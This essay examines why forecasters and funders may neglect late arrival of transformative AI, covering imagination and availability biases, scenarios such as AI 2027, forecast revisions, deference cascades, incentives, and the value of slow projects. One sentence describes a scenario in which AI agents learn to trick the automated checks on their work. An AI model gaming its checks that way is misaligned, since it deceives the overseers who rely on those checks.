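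People can't judge when transformative AI will arrive by counting past cases, because there are none. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that for one-off events like this, people try to make up a story that leads from the present to the event, and the event seems likelier if the story comes easily. They also suggested that people tend to choose simple stories in which most things stay as they are, and that one compelling story can make it harder to think of others that end differently. This part of their paper is speculation, but it fits AI quite well. To imagine arrival in 2028, people need only today's companies and a few more rounds of improvement, but to imagine arrival in 2045, they have to work out what delayed AI and what else changed in nearly twenty years.

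Availability can also make people underrate AI at every date. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which flood plain managers prepared for floods no larger than those they had recently seen. Nobody has seen AI transform the world, so a minister who doesn't follow the field may find it hard to imagine. This would fit Ord's impression that governments neglect early arrival while some specialists neglect late arrival.

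### Whether imagining an event makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the last championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups didn't differ in the season record they predicted.

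Other researchers have found much the same. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews studies and reports that explaining or imagining a possibility made people more confident in it. To do this, people have to assume for a while that the possibility is true, and the review argues that this changes how they look for and judge evidence, at the expense of the alternatives. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), summarising earlier work, say that merely specifying a future event makes people think it more likely.

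Repeatedly imagining an event also seems to make it more plausible to people. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a small brain-imaging study, participants gave events they had imagined often an average plausibility rating of 2.93, compared with 2.60 for events they had imagined less often. The difference is consistent but not large.

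A student who imagines an election for a few minutes is in a very different position from a funder who has read AI forecasts for years. Carroll's football result also suggests that a vivid story affects some kinds of prediction more than others. Such a story may have less influence on a forecaster who combines separate estimates to get a date than on a planner who asks herself whether AI by 2030 "feels" likely.

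### Stories set in 2027 and stories set in 2040

*AI 2027*, the best-known detailed story about advanced AI, is set in 2027 because of how its authors wrote it. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It ends in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. Tversky and Kahneman thought that dwelling on a very bad outcome would make it seem more likely, so a story like this should have that effect.

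Lifland told AXRP that the authors had faced a trade-off, because a vague story is more likely to be true but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of being entirely right, but the details also make it easy to imagine.

Comparable stories about late arrival are hard to find. The obvious candidate is *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's second big scenario, published in July 2026, but the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments hadn't delayed it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario as a proposal to slow AI down.

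Despite its title, *AI 2040* isn't about late transformative AI either. By the mid-2030s in the story, only 8% of Americans have paid work. Ord counts AI as transformative once it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, so by his definition it has probably arrived in the story before 2036. A planner won't learn much from the story about what her slow project would do if AI arrives late.

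CFG, a European think tank, comes closer with "The Plateau", one of five scenarios it has published. Progress slows because useful data runs short and AI agents learn to trick the automated checks on their work instead of learning to do it well. The scenario explains clearly how progress could stall, but it describes the models of 2026 as still struggling with basic reasoning. A reader who has used the real models may conclude that events have already refuted it.

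People who plan for climate change have a similar problem. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* proposes that a possible future is more likely to guide action when people can follow it as a connected series of events. People can understand a distant target but still find it hard to imagine living through. Late AI is even harder to write about because it could be late for very different reasons, and no single story can cover them all.

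Readers can also check detailed stories, a benefit that the experiments on imagination leave out. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared *AI 2027* with events and found that China apparently hadn't merged its AI projects, though in the story it does so by mid-2026. Their largest forecasting error was on a survey measure of public attention to AI. Kokotajlo uses these comparisons in his forecasts. He calculates that the automated coder will arrive in mid-2027 if events keep moving at 75% of the story's speed, and in early 2028 if they move at 60%. A scenario with dated steps towards arrival in 2045 would let forecasters check how closely events were following a slow path too.

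### Releases have dates and most obstacles don't

A new model has a name, a release date and usually a table of test scores. The things that could delay advanced AI, such as a shortage of data in some field or businesses being slow to change how they work, are mostly gradual, so journalists have little to report about them and people who work on AI have less to tell each other.

*Availability*, an essay on Read the Sequences, describes what may be the same effect in a 1978 study of causes of death. People thought accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. One explanation is that people hear more about murders than suicides.

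For AI this is only a plausible parallel. Some delays do come from events with dates, such as a new law or a company's decision to postpone a model. Only a count of news stories could show whether these events get less attention than releases.

Even professional forecasters overlook gradual obstacles. Until recently, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model left out the time companies would need to retrain their AI models whenever researchers improved the methods. Including it made predicted progress after automation somewhat slower. Lifland and colleagues say there may be similar obstacles they haven't thought of yet.

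Lifland sets his forecast later than the model's, partly because of data shortages and partly to allow for problems that nobody has identified. He did the same when the group wrote *AI 2027*. The model then gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. A forecaster can allow for obstacles without being able to picture them, but a planner who relies on what comes to mind will leave them out.

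Evidence for late arrival also gives planners a less specific future to imagine. When asked whether another year of data would make its forecasts more certain, the AI Futures Project replied that it would probably be at least slightly more confident if AI looked closer or about as far away as before. If AI looked further away, the project might become less confident, because the probability would spread over more years. News of fast progress can change a forecast from "around 2030" to "probably 2028", while news of slow progress can change it to some time in the next few decades.

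### How the forecasts have moved

If recent progress influences people too much, their forecasts might show it. Ord reproduces an 80,000 Hours chart in which the average forecast time to AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, falls from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. More recently, the site's median for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, has moved later. The AI Futures Project has published its authors' past medians, which have moved both earlier and later.

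| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AGI | About 50 years away | About 5 years away, five years on |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | April 2027 (seen August 2025) | August 2028 (seen July 2026) |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 (February 2025) | Around 2030 (November 2025) |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 (April 2025) | 2035 (November 2025) |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 (December 2025) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
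| Lifland, automated coder | Early 2032 (December 2025) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |

Over five years, the Metaculus forecast of the time remaining until advanced AI shortened by 45 years, so the predicted date moved about 40 years earlier. ChatGPT was released during the same period. Its release was both vivid and informative, so the change in the forecast alone can't show whether the vividness or the information mattered more.

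The median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later in 11 months, but some of that shift is the usual drift as time passes without arrival. A forecaster whose median always stayed 20 months away would have moved from April 2027 to March 2028 without changing her mind. That leaves only five months to explain, and a forecast with a long late tail could account for those too. Still, companies kept releasing better models throughout that period and the median didn't move earlier, so new releases evidently don't always have that effect.

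The changes in forecasts during 2025 look more like swings. Wiblin (2026) recalls that short timelines spread quickly through the AI world early that year, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In the second half of the year, forecasts became later than they had been before those models existed. He asks whether the cause was mood, confusion or a series of research results that nobody could have predicted. Either an overreaction followed by a correction or encouraging evidence followed by disappointing evidence could produce this pattern.

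In April 2026, the AI Futures Project listed its reasons for moving its forecasts earlier, which show where an impressive release influenced them. Its forecasting model relied on METR's *time horizons*. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the project switched to METR's revised measurements and added several new AI models. The forecasters also shortened their estimate of how long the horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. These changes were based largely on data.

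Kokotajlo made one other change. He had thought that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years, and he lowered this to one year because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from three years to one removes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ doublings, which is worth about six to nine months at the doubling times he had used. His median moved by about a year and a half in total, so his impression of one model may account for a third to a half of the shift. (The share is smaller if the horizon grows faster and faster, as the group's model allows.)

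He may well have been right. Seeing what a model with a known time horizon can do is a sensible way to judge how long a horizon the full job requires. But he could not measure whether one year was a better guess than three, and a vivid example has the most influence when there is no other evidence. By August, Lifland and colleagues were calling this a huge weakness of the method and had added two others. They also acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results while choosing most of their inputs.

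Some changes in forecasts are just noise. A forecaster who commented on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then moved slightly later after thinking more carefully, and remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". If a forecast can shift just because its author thought about it longer, a small move after a release isn't much evidence of either bias or learning.

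### Telling an update from a vivid impression

Progress is evidence, so a forecaster who moves their date earlier after an impressive release may be reasoning well. If exciting releases had made forecasters overreact, they should have predicted too much progress. Todd found that over 18 months, nearly all of them predicted less than occurred. His scores cover forecasts of short-term progress, not of when transformative AI will arrive, so forecasters could still be extrapolating too far. But it seems unlikely that they were too easily impressed by the releases they had already seen.

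Even if a vivid AI release biased a funder's forecast, her plans could still match that forecast. She neglects late arrival when the release draws her attention to early dates without much changing the probabilities she assigns.

A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose she accepts Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast and then sees a release that is twice as likely if AI will arrive by January 2029 as it is if AI will arrive later or never. Her chance of arrival by January 2029 should rise from 28% to

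$$\frac{2 \times 0.28}{2 \times 0.28 + 0.72} \approx 0.44$$

and her chance of arrival after January 2037, or never, should fall from 24% to about 19%. This is strong evidence for a single release, and four-fifths of the late probability survives it. She has good reason to fund somewhat less slow work. If slow projects stop coming up in her meetings altogether, she is acting as if the release had been far more informative. For late arrival to drop to 5%, the release would have to be about 15 times as likely in the early case.

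A forecaster's past revisions can also help show whether she overreacts to news. If she expects to move her date earlier next month, she should move it now, so she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. She is overreacting if her date jumps earlier after each release and then drifts back, and underreacting if it keeps moving earlier with each release. By this test, the long move toward earlier dates on Metaculus looks more like years of underreaction, while the swing in 2025 looks more like overreaction. Vivid news should cause overreaction, so it doesn't explain the longer trend. One run of surprises could produce either pattern by chance, so the test needs many forecasts over several years.

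A forecast should also move only so much in total. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, the squares of all her later changes should add up, on average, to $p(1-p)$ by the time everyone knows the answer. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that sum is 0.25, enough for about six changes of 20 percentage points. Someone who regularly swings that far after every major release is responding to more than the evidence.

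Disappointing releases should move people's forecasts as much as equally informative impressive ones. To check whether they do, a researcher has to measure changes in probability, because the same change can move the median by different numbers of years. In Kokotajlo's March forecast, each year up to January 2033 has about 9 percentage points of probability, and each of the next four has about 3. A 10-point change therefore moves the median by about one year in the first period and about three in the second. In 2025, Lifland moved his forecast four years later, which may have been no bigger a change in probability than moving it a year or two earlier would have been.

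The AI Futures authors do respond to disappointment, and they opened the April post by reminding readers that they had said they would update in both directions. The funders and advisers who read them may be less careful. They notice impressive releases without trying, but they can easily miss a disappointing year, because it is often just a year in which something didn't happen. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to predict that year's test scores, company revenues, speed-up from AI and public opinion. A planner who writes down predictions like these can tell whether a release was better than she expected or only better than the last one. She can also notice when a quiet few months should make her expect advanced AI later.

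## How communities converge on early dates

A planner learns much of what she knows about AI forecasts from the people around her. If nearly all of her colleagues expect transformative AI by about 2030, she may stop considering arrival in 2045, even though none of them has ruled it out. Colleagues can agree on an early date because they copy each other's forecasts, people who expect late arrival never joined the group, early dates attract money, or disagreeing is unpleasant.

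### Following someone else's forecast

Few planners have time to build their own forecast, so most adopt someone else's (*deference*). In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked users of the online forums EA Forum and LessWrong whose views on AI arrival they deferred to most, second most and third most. The survey was open to anyone, and 91 people responded.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondent's own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, who had published a long forecast for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Weighting first choices more heavily than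 third choices hardly changed the results.

These forecasters weren't independent. Clarke and McCaffary group Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano because their views depend on similar assumptions. Kokotajlo has since explained that he went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the inputs he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030. So someone who followed both was partly relying on two versions of the same model.

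The survey doesn't show a pull towards early dates. Cotra's median moved from 2050 in 2020 to 2040 by the time of the survey, so anyone who adopted her forecast gave a 50% chance to arrival after 2040. ChatGPT came out the following month, and respondents may then have changed whose forecasts they followed. Respondents were also self-selected, and they may have disagreed about how much thought it takes to call a view their own. One reader suspected that some claimed to have their own view because they would be embarrassed not to have one.

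When he launched the survey, Clarke (2022) wrote in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that he suspected only a small fraction of the people who name a date have worked it out themselves. He worried that the rest may be treating each other's dates as separate evidence when those dates all come from the same ten or so people. He asked anyone repeating a forecast to say whose it was.

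Suppose ten people tell a funder that AI will arrive by 2030. Eight of them took the date from the same forecaster and the other two worked it out for themselves, so she has heard three independent opinions. Suppose also that she started with even odds, and that an independent forecaster is twice as likely to say "by 2030" if it is true as if it is false. Three opinions raise the odds to $2^3$, or 8 to 1, which leaves an 11% chance of later arrival. If she counts all ten, and so counts the same forecaster eight times, the odds become $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of later arrival falls to 0.1%. Even a count of three may be too high if all three forecasters relied on the same METR measurements.

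One EA Forum user described a real chain of this kind. In 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach some milestone, and when he asked why, they said smart people they trusted expected it. He spoke to a couple of these trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. Deferring to him was a good idea, but the people who repeated his prediction added very little to it.

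Hearing someone's reasons only partly solves the problem. Another reader of Clarke's post pointed out that people who hear a technical argument for an early date may think they are judging the argument, when they are mostly trusting whoever chose to pass it on. They don't know whether that person would have passed on the counterarguments too.

Long experience isn't a sufficient reason for planners to trust a forecaster. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that a series of dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions by Yudkowsky at least offsets his early and extensive work on AI risk, and that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers.

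### How a cascade starts

In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all settle on the wrong answer by learning from each other. In their model of an *information cascade*, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has private evidence that is more likely to be right than wrong, and can see what earlier people chose but not their evidence.

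Suppose the options are "early" and "late", and each person's evidence is right 70% of the time.

1. The first person announces whatever her evidence suggests.
2. The second does the same if his evidence agrees with her choice. If it doesn't, he has one piece of evidence on each side and tosses a coin.
3. If both said "early", the third person says "early" too, even if her own evidence points to "late", because theirs probably outweighs it.
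4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have said "early" anyway. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

A long line of people will settle on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, hardly better than the 30% error rate of one person working alone. If 100 of them pooled their evidence, they would almost never be wrong.

A cascade can just as easily settle on a late date. It can also reverse quickly, because the agreement rests on so little evidence that one striking public event can outweigh it. The swing in forecasts during 2025 would fit this pattern, though there are other possible explanations.

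The cascade depends on people announcing only which option they chose. If they announced probabilities, each person could work out what the others had learned and add her own evidence. "Short timelines" and "long timelines" are bad ways to pass on a forecast because they work much like the two options in the model. *What are the numbers in mind* describes what seemed to be several hundred longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) becoming confident that AI would arrive much sooner than forecasters had predicted. Its writer had read dozens of their opinions but couldn't tell whether they meant 5 to 10 years or 10 to 20, because almost none included a number.

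Some people try to avoid double counting by giving two forecasts, one made before taking other people's views into account and one made after. One commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought gave perhaps a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and added that deferring to other experts wouldn't move these dates much later. Anyone using this forecast can tell that it is mostly the commenter's own. Keeping the two forecasts separate takes some discipline because they tend to blend over time.

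A few years earlier, a forecaster who expected advanced AI to arrive early had polled his readers for both their own impressions and the forecasts they settled on after considering other people's views. Their own impressions were notably earlier, so deference seems to have been making dates later at that time.

### Who joins and who speaks up

A group can also come to favour early dates without anyone changing their mind. The research group AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to go into AI. Experts' forecasts would then reflect that optimism as well as their knowledge, and AI Impacts thought the resulting bias could amount to decades.

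To see how quickly selection adds up, suppose that equal numbers of students expect early and late arrival. Those who expect it early are three times as likely to take a job in AI safety, and, once there, twice as likely to talk about dates. A newcomer will hear six people predict early arrival for every one who predicts late arrival. (The ratios are invented.)

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives an example of the second step. In it, ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, while the other five have no reason to. A reader who collects the predictions finds only the five early ones and doesn't learn that the other five writers disagree. Repetition adds to this bias. The EA Forum post *Even after GPT-4* points out that a guess that AI will come shockingly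 soon is more interesting to pass on than a guess of some time in the 2100s.

Survey data that would show how much selection matters is hard to find. AGI researchers have tended to expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers do, as we would expect from selection. But AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* offers two other explanations. AGI researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, as people usually are, or they may be close enough to the work to see something others haven't yet noticed.

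The largest survey has a similar limitation. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and checked whether some groups were more likely than others to respond. That check can't detect selection into the field, because everyone invited had already published at a leading AI venue. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. AI safety specialists often give much earlier dates, but their definitions differ too.

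AI Impacts suggested comparing surveys with public statements, since people who expect late arrival may answer a questionnaire but are less likely to volunteer a prediction. When it looked at this in the 2010s, the differences seemed fairly small, which suggests that public statements overrepresented early dates by less than the example of the ten books implies.

The early dates can be right even if selection helps explain why people hold them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the leaders of AI companies are an obviously optimistic group, but their recent forecasts have been among the most accurate. Some people may have joined the field early because they understood the evidence early.

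Training programmes could test whether their members agree on early dates because of selection or deference. They could ask every applicant for a full forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, then ask everyone again two years later, including the people they rejected. If successful applicants already expected AI by 2030 when they applied, selection explains most of the agreement. If only those who joined moved towards 2030, they either learned something that changed their forecasts or deferred to colleagues.

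### Money

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that incentives in the AI field distort forecasts towards early dates. Optimistic entrepreneurs usually raise more money than cautious ones, and an AI project looks more valuable if powerful AI is close. One of her examples was Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his team would simulate a human brain within ten years. By her account, the European Union gave his Human Brain Project €1.3 billion. Another was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build intelligent computers that began in 1982. When it ended, the *New York Times* reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had exaggerated the threat from Japan to win government money.

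Taylor also thought that the way AI researchers treat critics protects early forecasts. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed things that deep learning couldn't do, prominent researchers objected that he hadn't offered a solution. If critics must propose a better way to build AI before doubting the current one, people who think nobody knows how to build it have no acceptable way to object. She thought most people were mainly deceiving themselves rather than lying deliberately.

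Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, and that many of those Taylor criticised were professors. He objected that she had listed only biases towards early dates, and said someone could write an equally convincing essay about biases towards late ones. Another reader said late dates looked more respectable because researchers who had lived through earlier collapses in AI funding were afraid of hype. Taylor accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream views, including fairly late dates, but didn't think she could honestly have made an equally strong case for the other side.

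Alexander's objection is a good one. If such examples are easy to find whichever way the overall bias runs, they are weak evidence of its direction. He suggested surveying AI researchers on what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would be much better evidence. One participant returned to the discussion six years later and wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their motives, had been right that others were underrating it.

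AI safety organisations have a different incentive, because most depend on a few funders. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI publication Transformer, describes a field in which funders and researchers often share offices, houses and friends, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.) An organisation with only one possible funder has a reason to adopt that funder's dates for advanced AI, whether early or late.

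Transformer also describes a way early dates could reinforce themselves. Researchers who expect AGI within two years may not want to spend months getting a paper through peer review, so they publish on forums such as LessWrong, where discussion is quick and many readers share their assumptions. Researchers with earlier dates therefore get less criticism from people who expect AGI later.

### The cost of disagreeing

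First-hand accounts of social pressure in the AI safety community are mostly about how dangerous AI is, not when it will arrive. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote that he had felt what seemed like pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk. He worried that his views would have been very different in a different social environment. He said the pressure could arise without malice, because someone who thinks the end of the world is imminent sees a person who disagrees as "at best useless and at worst harmful". People might react the same way to someone who forecasts AI in 2050, for fear that the forecast will make others relax.

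One person sceptical of AI risk said he hadn't felt much pressure to change his views, but that the community had mostly ignored his arguments. Ignoring dissenters could be enough to remove late dates from the discussion, because people rarely keep making an argument that nobody answers.

Others have felt pressure in the opposite direction. One researcher recalled that academic peers discouraged them from giving even a 20% chance to AGI from scaling up existing methods, and that this delayed their move into AI safety. Another person remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take early arrival seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would learn that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

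Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argues that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, especially those in Oxford, wrongly expected AI to be far off, and that this belief controlled funding before ChatGPT. His main example is Cotra's 2020 report, which gave a median of 30 years. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that views like the report's would decide whether MIRI got money. He is not impressed that the funder tolerated dissent or conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He asks whether anyone who expected early arrival controlled substantial funding.

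Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of neglecting early arrival by acknowledging the possibility and then not acting on it. Others may now be neglecting late arrival in the same way. His test of who controlled the money is a good one for both kinds of neglect.

Several people disputed Yudkowsky's history. MacAskill remembered close advisers to Open Philanthropy who expected AI within 10 to 20 years, and thought people around the funder generally gave earlier dates than Cotra's report. Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 with eight people, mostly staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who each drew a full forecast of when AGI would arrive without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, far earlier than Yudkowsky says Oxford expected.

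The most direct answer to his question about money came on LessWrong, where he had also posted *Contradict my take*. One person replied that many Open Philanthropy staff thought they could do more good if AI came early, and that most AI safety funding had probably gone to work aimed at arrival within 30 years and a risk of disaster above 10%. Yudkowsky answered that funders who treat early arrival as a remote possibility tend to pay for papers that do more harm than good. Neither gave a breakdown of the grants.

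Yudkowsky also said that a contest for essays that could change Open Philanthropy's views gave all its prize money to arguments for later dates or lower risk. He suspected that outside forecasters, too, had learned which kind of disagreement the funder wanted. Someone replied that superforecasters had simply underestimated AI progress, as most people did. This person pointed out that in 2022 superforecasters expected the largest AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra's 2020 report had predicted runs costing $1 billion in 2025.

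Part of the dispute is about definitions. The researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra was forecasting AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, and that his own median for this is still around 2045. People who think her date is too late may have an easier milestone in mind.

### Whether the range narrows or only moves

Some of these processes remove late dates from consideration, while others only make them less likely. To see the difference, suppose that half of a group expects AI in 10 years on average and the other half in 30. Everyone is also uncertain, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 years. Ignoring the "never" cases, the variance of the group's combined forecast, which is the square of its standard deviation, has two parts:

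$$\underbrace{10^2}_{\text{each person's uncertainty}} + \underbrace{10^2}_{\text{disagreement between people}} = 200$$

so its standard deviation is about 14 years.

If the late half copies the early half's whole forecast, the group's average falls from 20 years to 10 and the two halves no longer disagree. The standard deviation falls to 10 years, which still leaves substantial probability on late arrival. Selection produces the same group forecast if the late half never joins. In both cases, the group's members can plan for late dates if they use their full forecasts.

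Double counting forecasts and passing on dates without their ranges do more damage, because they also reduce each person's own uncertainty. A planner who treats a colleague's confident "2030" as further independent evidence can end up giving late arrival almost no probability, even if the original forecaster gave it one chance in four.

Incentives mainly shift the centre of people's forecasts, and they have moved it both earlier and later. People who fear the consequences of dissent also avoid giving whichever dates are unpopular at the time. Around 2018 those seem to have been the early dates, at least in public. People in some AI safety circles may now be avoiding late dates for the same reason, but there is little evidence for that.

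Selection and pressure not to dissent could also lead a funder to neglect late arrival without changing her forecast. The colleagues most likely to propose a project for 2045 may have left, never joined or stopped arguing.

A funder could guard against this by repeating Ord's exercise before each funding round. Staff would privately draw their full forecasts, note whose views they had relied on, and then compare. If they collectively gave late arrival a 20% chance and nobody had proposed a project for it, the funder could assign someone to find one.

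## The belief that AI will solve other problems anyway

A funder offered a project for 2045 may still turn it down because she expects AI to make it unnecessary. If AI can soon cure diseases and cut emissions cheaply, people who spend fifteen years on the same problems are wasting their time. This argument applies to almost every cause except AI itself, so it could lead to neglect well beyond the small group of specialists Ord worries about.

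The strongest case for this belief is that research is slow mainly because skilled people are scarce, and many copies of an AI that matched top experts could run at once. Suppose AI does in one year what people do in ten. If it arrives four years into a ten-year project to cure a disease, it would need a year to find the cure from scratch, or about seven months if it built on the human researchers' results. The four years of human work would then have brought the cure forward by about five months. AI would probably also make the world richer, which would make the treatment easier to pay for.

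Human work on a problem is wasted only if AI arrives before that work would have produced results, is able to solve the problem, and is used to solve it. People can easily focus so much on what AI will be able to do that they forget to consider when it will arrive.

### How much of the value is left

If AI arrives after the work has paid off, or never arrives, the argument gives no reason to value the work any less. If AI arrives first, the work keeps its value only where the problem persists and still matters. Let $s$ be the share of those early cases in which it does. Then

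$$\text{value kept} = P(\text{late}) + P(\text{early}) \times s$$

where "late" means after this particular project pays off, not after 2036. For a project that pays off in January 2033, Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast gave a 37% chance that AI would arrive later or never. If $s$ is 30%, the project keeps

$$0.37 + 0.63 \times 0.30 \approx 0.56$$

or 56% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. Someone who dismisses it because AI will solve the problem anyway is treating that 56% as zero.

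A share of 30% is already quite generous to the argument. Suppose that a quarter of early arrivals end in a catastrophe, after which nobody needs the cure. In the other cases there is an 80% chance that AI can find one, and then a 75% chance that somebody develops it and gets it to patients. AI therefore solves the problem in 60% of the cases without a catastrophe, and $s$ is $0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.30$. (All of these numbers are invented.)

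Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that AI arrives in time and solves the problem is only $0.63 \times 0.75 \times 0.60$, or about 28%. There is a further 16% chance that an early catastrophe makes the work pointless. A planner who applies belief digitization at every step would be certain that AI will arrive in time and solve the problem.

The table shows how the value kept changes with the date and the share, using the same forecast.

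| Work pays off in | $s$ = 0 | $s$ = 30% | $s$ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 80% | 89% |
| January 2033 | 37% | 56% | 75% |
| January 2037 | 24% | 47% | 70% |

The formula assumes that all of a project's benefit comes at once. A vaccine finished in 2033 would protect people every year, but if AI produced a better one in 2040, the first vaccine would add little after that. For work like this, a planner should apply the formula to each year's benefit separately, which will discount later years more. AI can therefore reduce the value of slow work even if it arrives after the work is finished, though the benefit from the years before it arrives remains.

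Many slow projects also prevent some harm before they finish. If a fifth of a programme's benefit comes before AI arrives and the rest in January 2033, it keeps $0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.56$, or about 65%, of its value.

The good done before AI arrives could also continue for a very long time. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill sees a reasonable chance that AI won't be better than humans within ten years, even if spending on it grows as far as it can. Like 80,000 Hours, he expects progress to slow in that case, which would probably make the remaining wait much longer. He wants effective altruists to prepare for this and to continue their work on global health and animal welfare while taking on new problems that AI will cause.

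People can make the argument without assuming a date by raising the discount rate, as *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* recommends. Raising it from 4% to 5% would make deworming look 19% less cost-effective. Even raising it from 4% to 7% would reduce the present value of a benefit ten years away by only about a quarter, and of one twenty years away by 43%. A funder might well drop a project whose value fell that much, but she would have compared it with the alternatives first.

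### Climate change

In October 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep to its climate goals. Schmidt was speaking at a conference run by a think tank that he funds, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. He answered that the world would miss those goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* reports. He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

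Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024) presented Schmidt's remarks as a call to build data centres. That is a fair reading, and a narrower claim than the argument about wasted work. Schmidt was objecting to limits on AI. In the quoted remarks, he didn't tell anyone to stop working on climate change or say when AI would solve it.

His reason also makes his bet look worse. If countries miss their goals because they are badly organised, they may be just as bad at using whatever AI invents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change* argues that the necessary technology already exists and that AI can't fix most of what is holding it back. It adds that the world can't wait for AI even if AI could help.

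Schmidt partly answers this. He expects companies to use energy more efficiently to avoid large power bills, which wouldn't need much political organisation. If AI made clean energy much cheaper than fossil fuels, companies might switch for the same reason. But the bet on AI adds emissions even if it fails. ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that data centres will produce 2.5 billion tons of carbon emissions through 2030, about three times as much as they would have without generative AI. If the AI meant to solve the problem arrives in 2045, those emissions will have been warming the planet for years.

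### Global health and disease research

*Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* applies the argument to global health. Its writer thinks that people who expect AI to go well should also expect extremely rapid economic growth, and so should be much less enthusiastic about deworming and other programmes that raise poor people's incomes over many years. This is reasonable, though the growth would have to reach the families who now receive deworming pills.

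In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines*, from February 2025, a biologist working on cures for chronic lung diseases considered two scenarios in which superintelligence comes soon. If it went horribly, the biologist wouldn't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it went wonderfully, nobody would need the help much. Both scenarios seemed to favour giving aggressively to global health now, though the biologist called them extreme and asked whether others saw things differently. Neither scenario covers late arrival. If superintelligence comes in 2050, people with lung disease will still need a cure in 2040, and money saved for them will still be useful.

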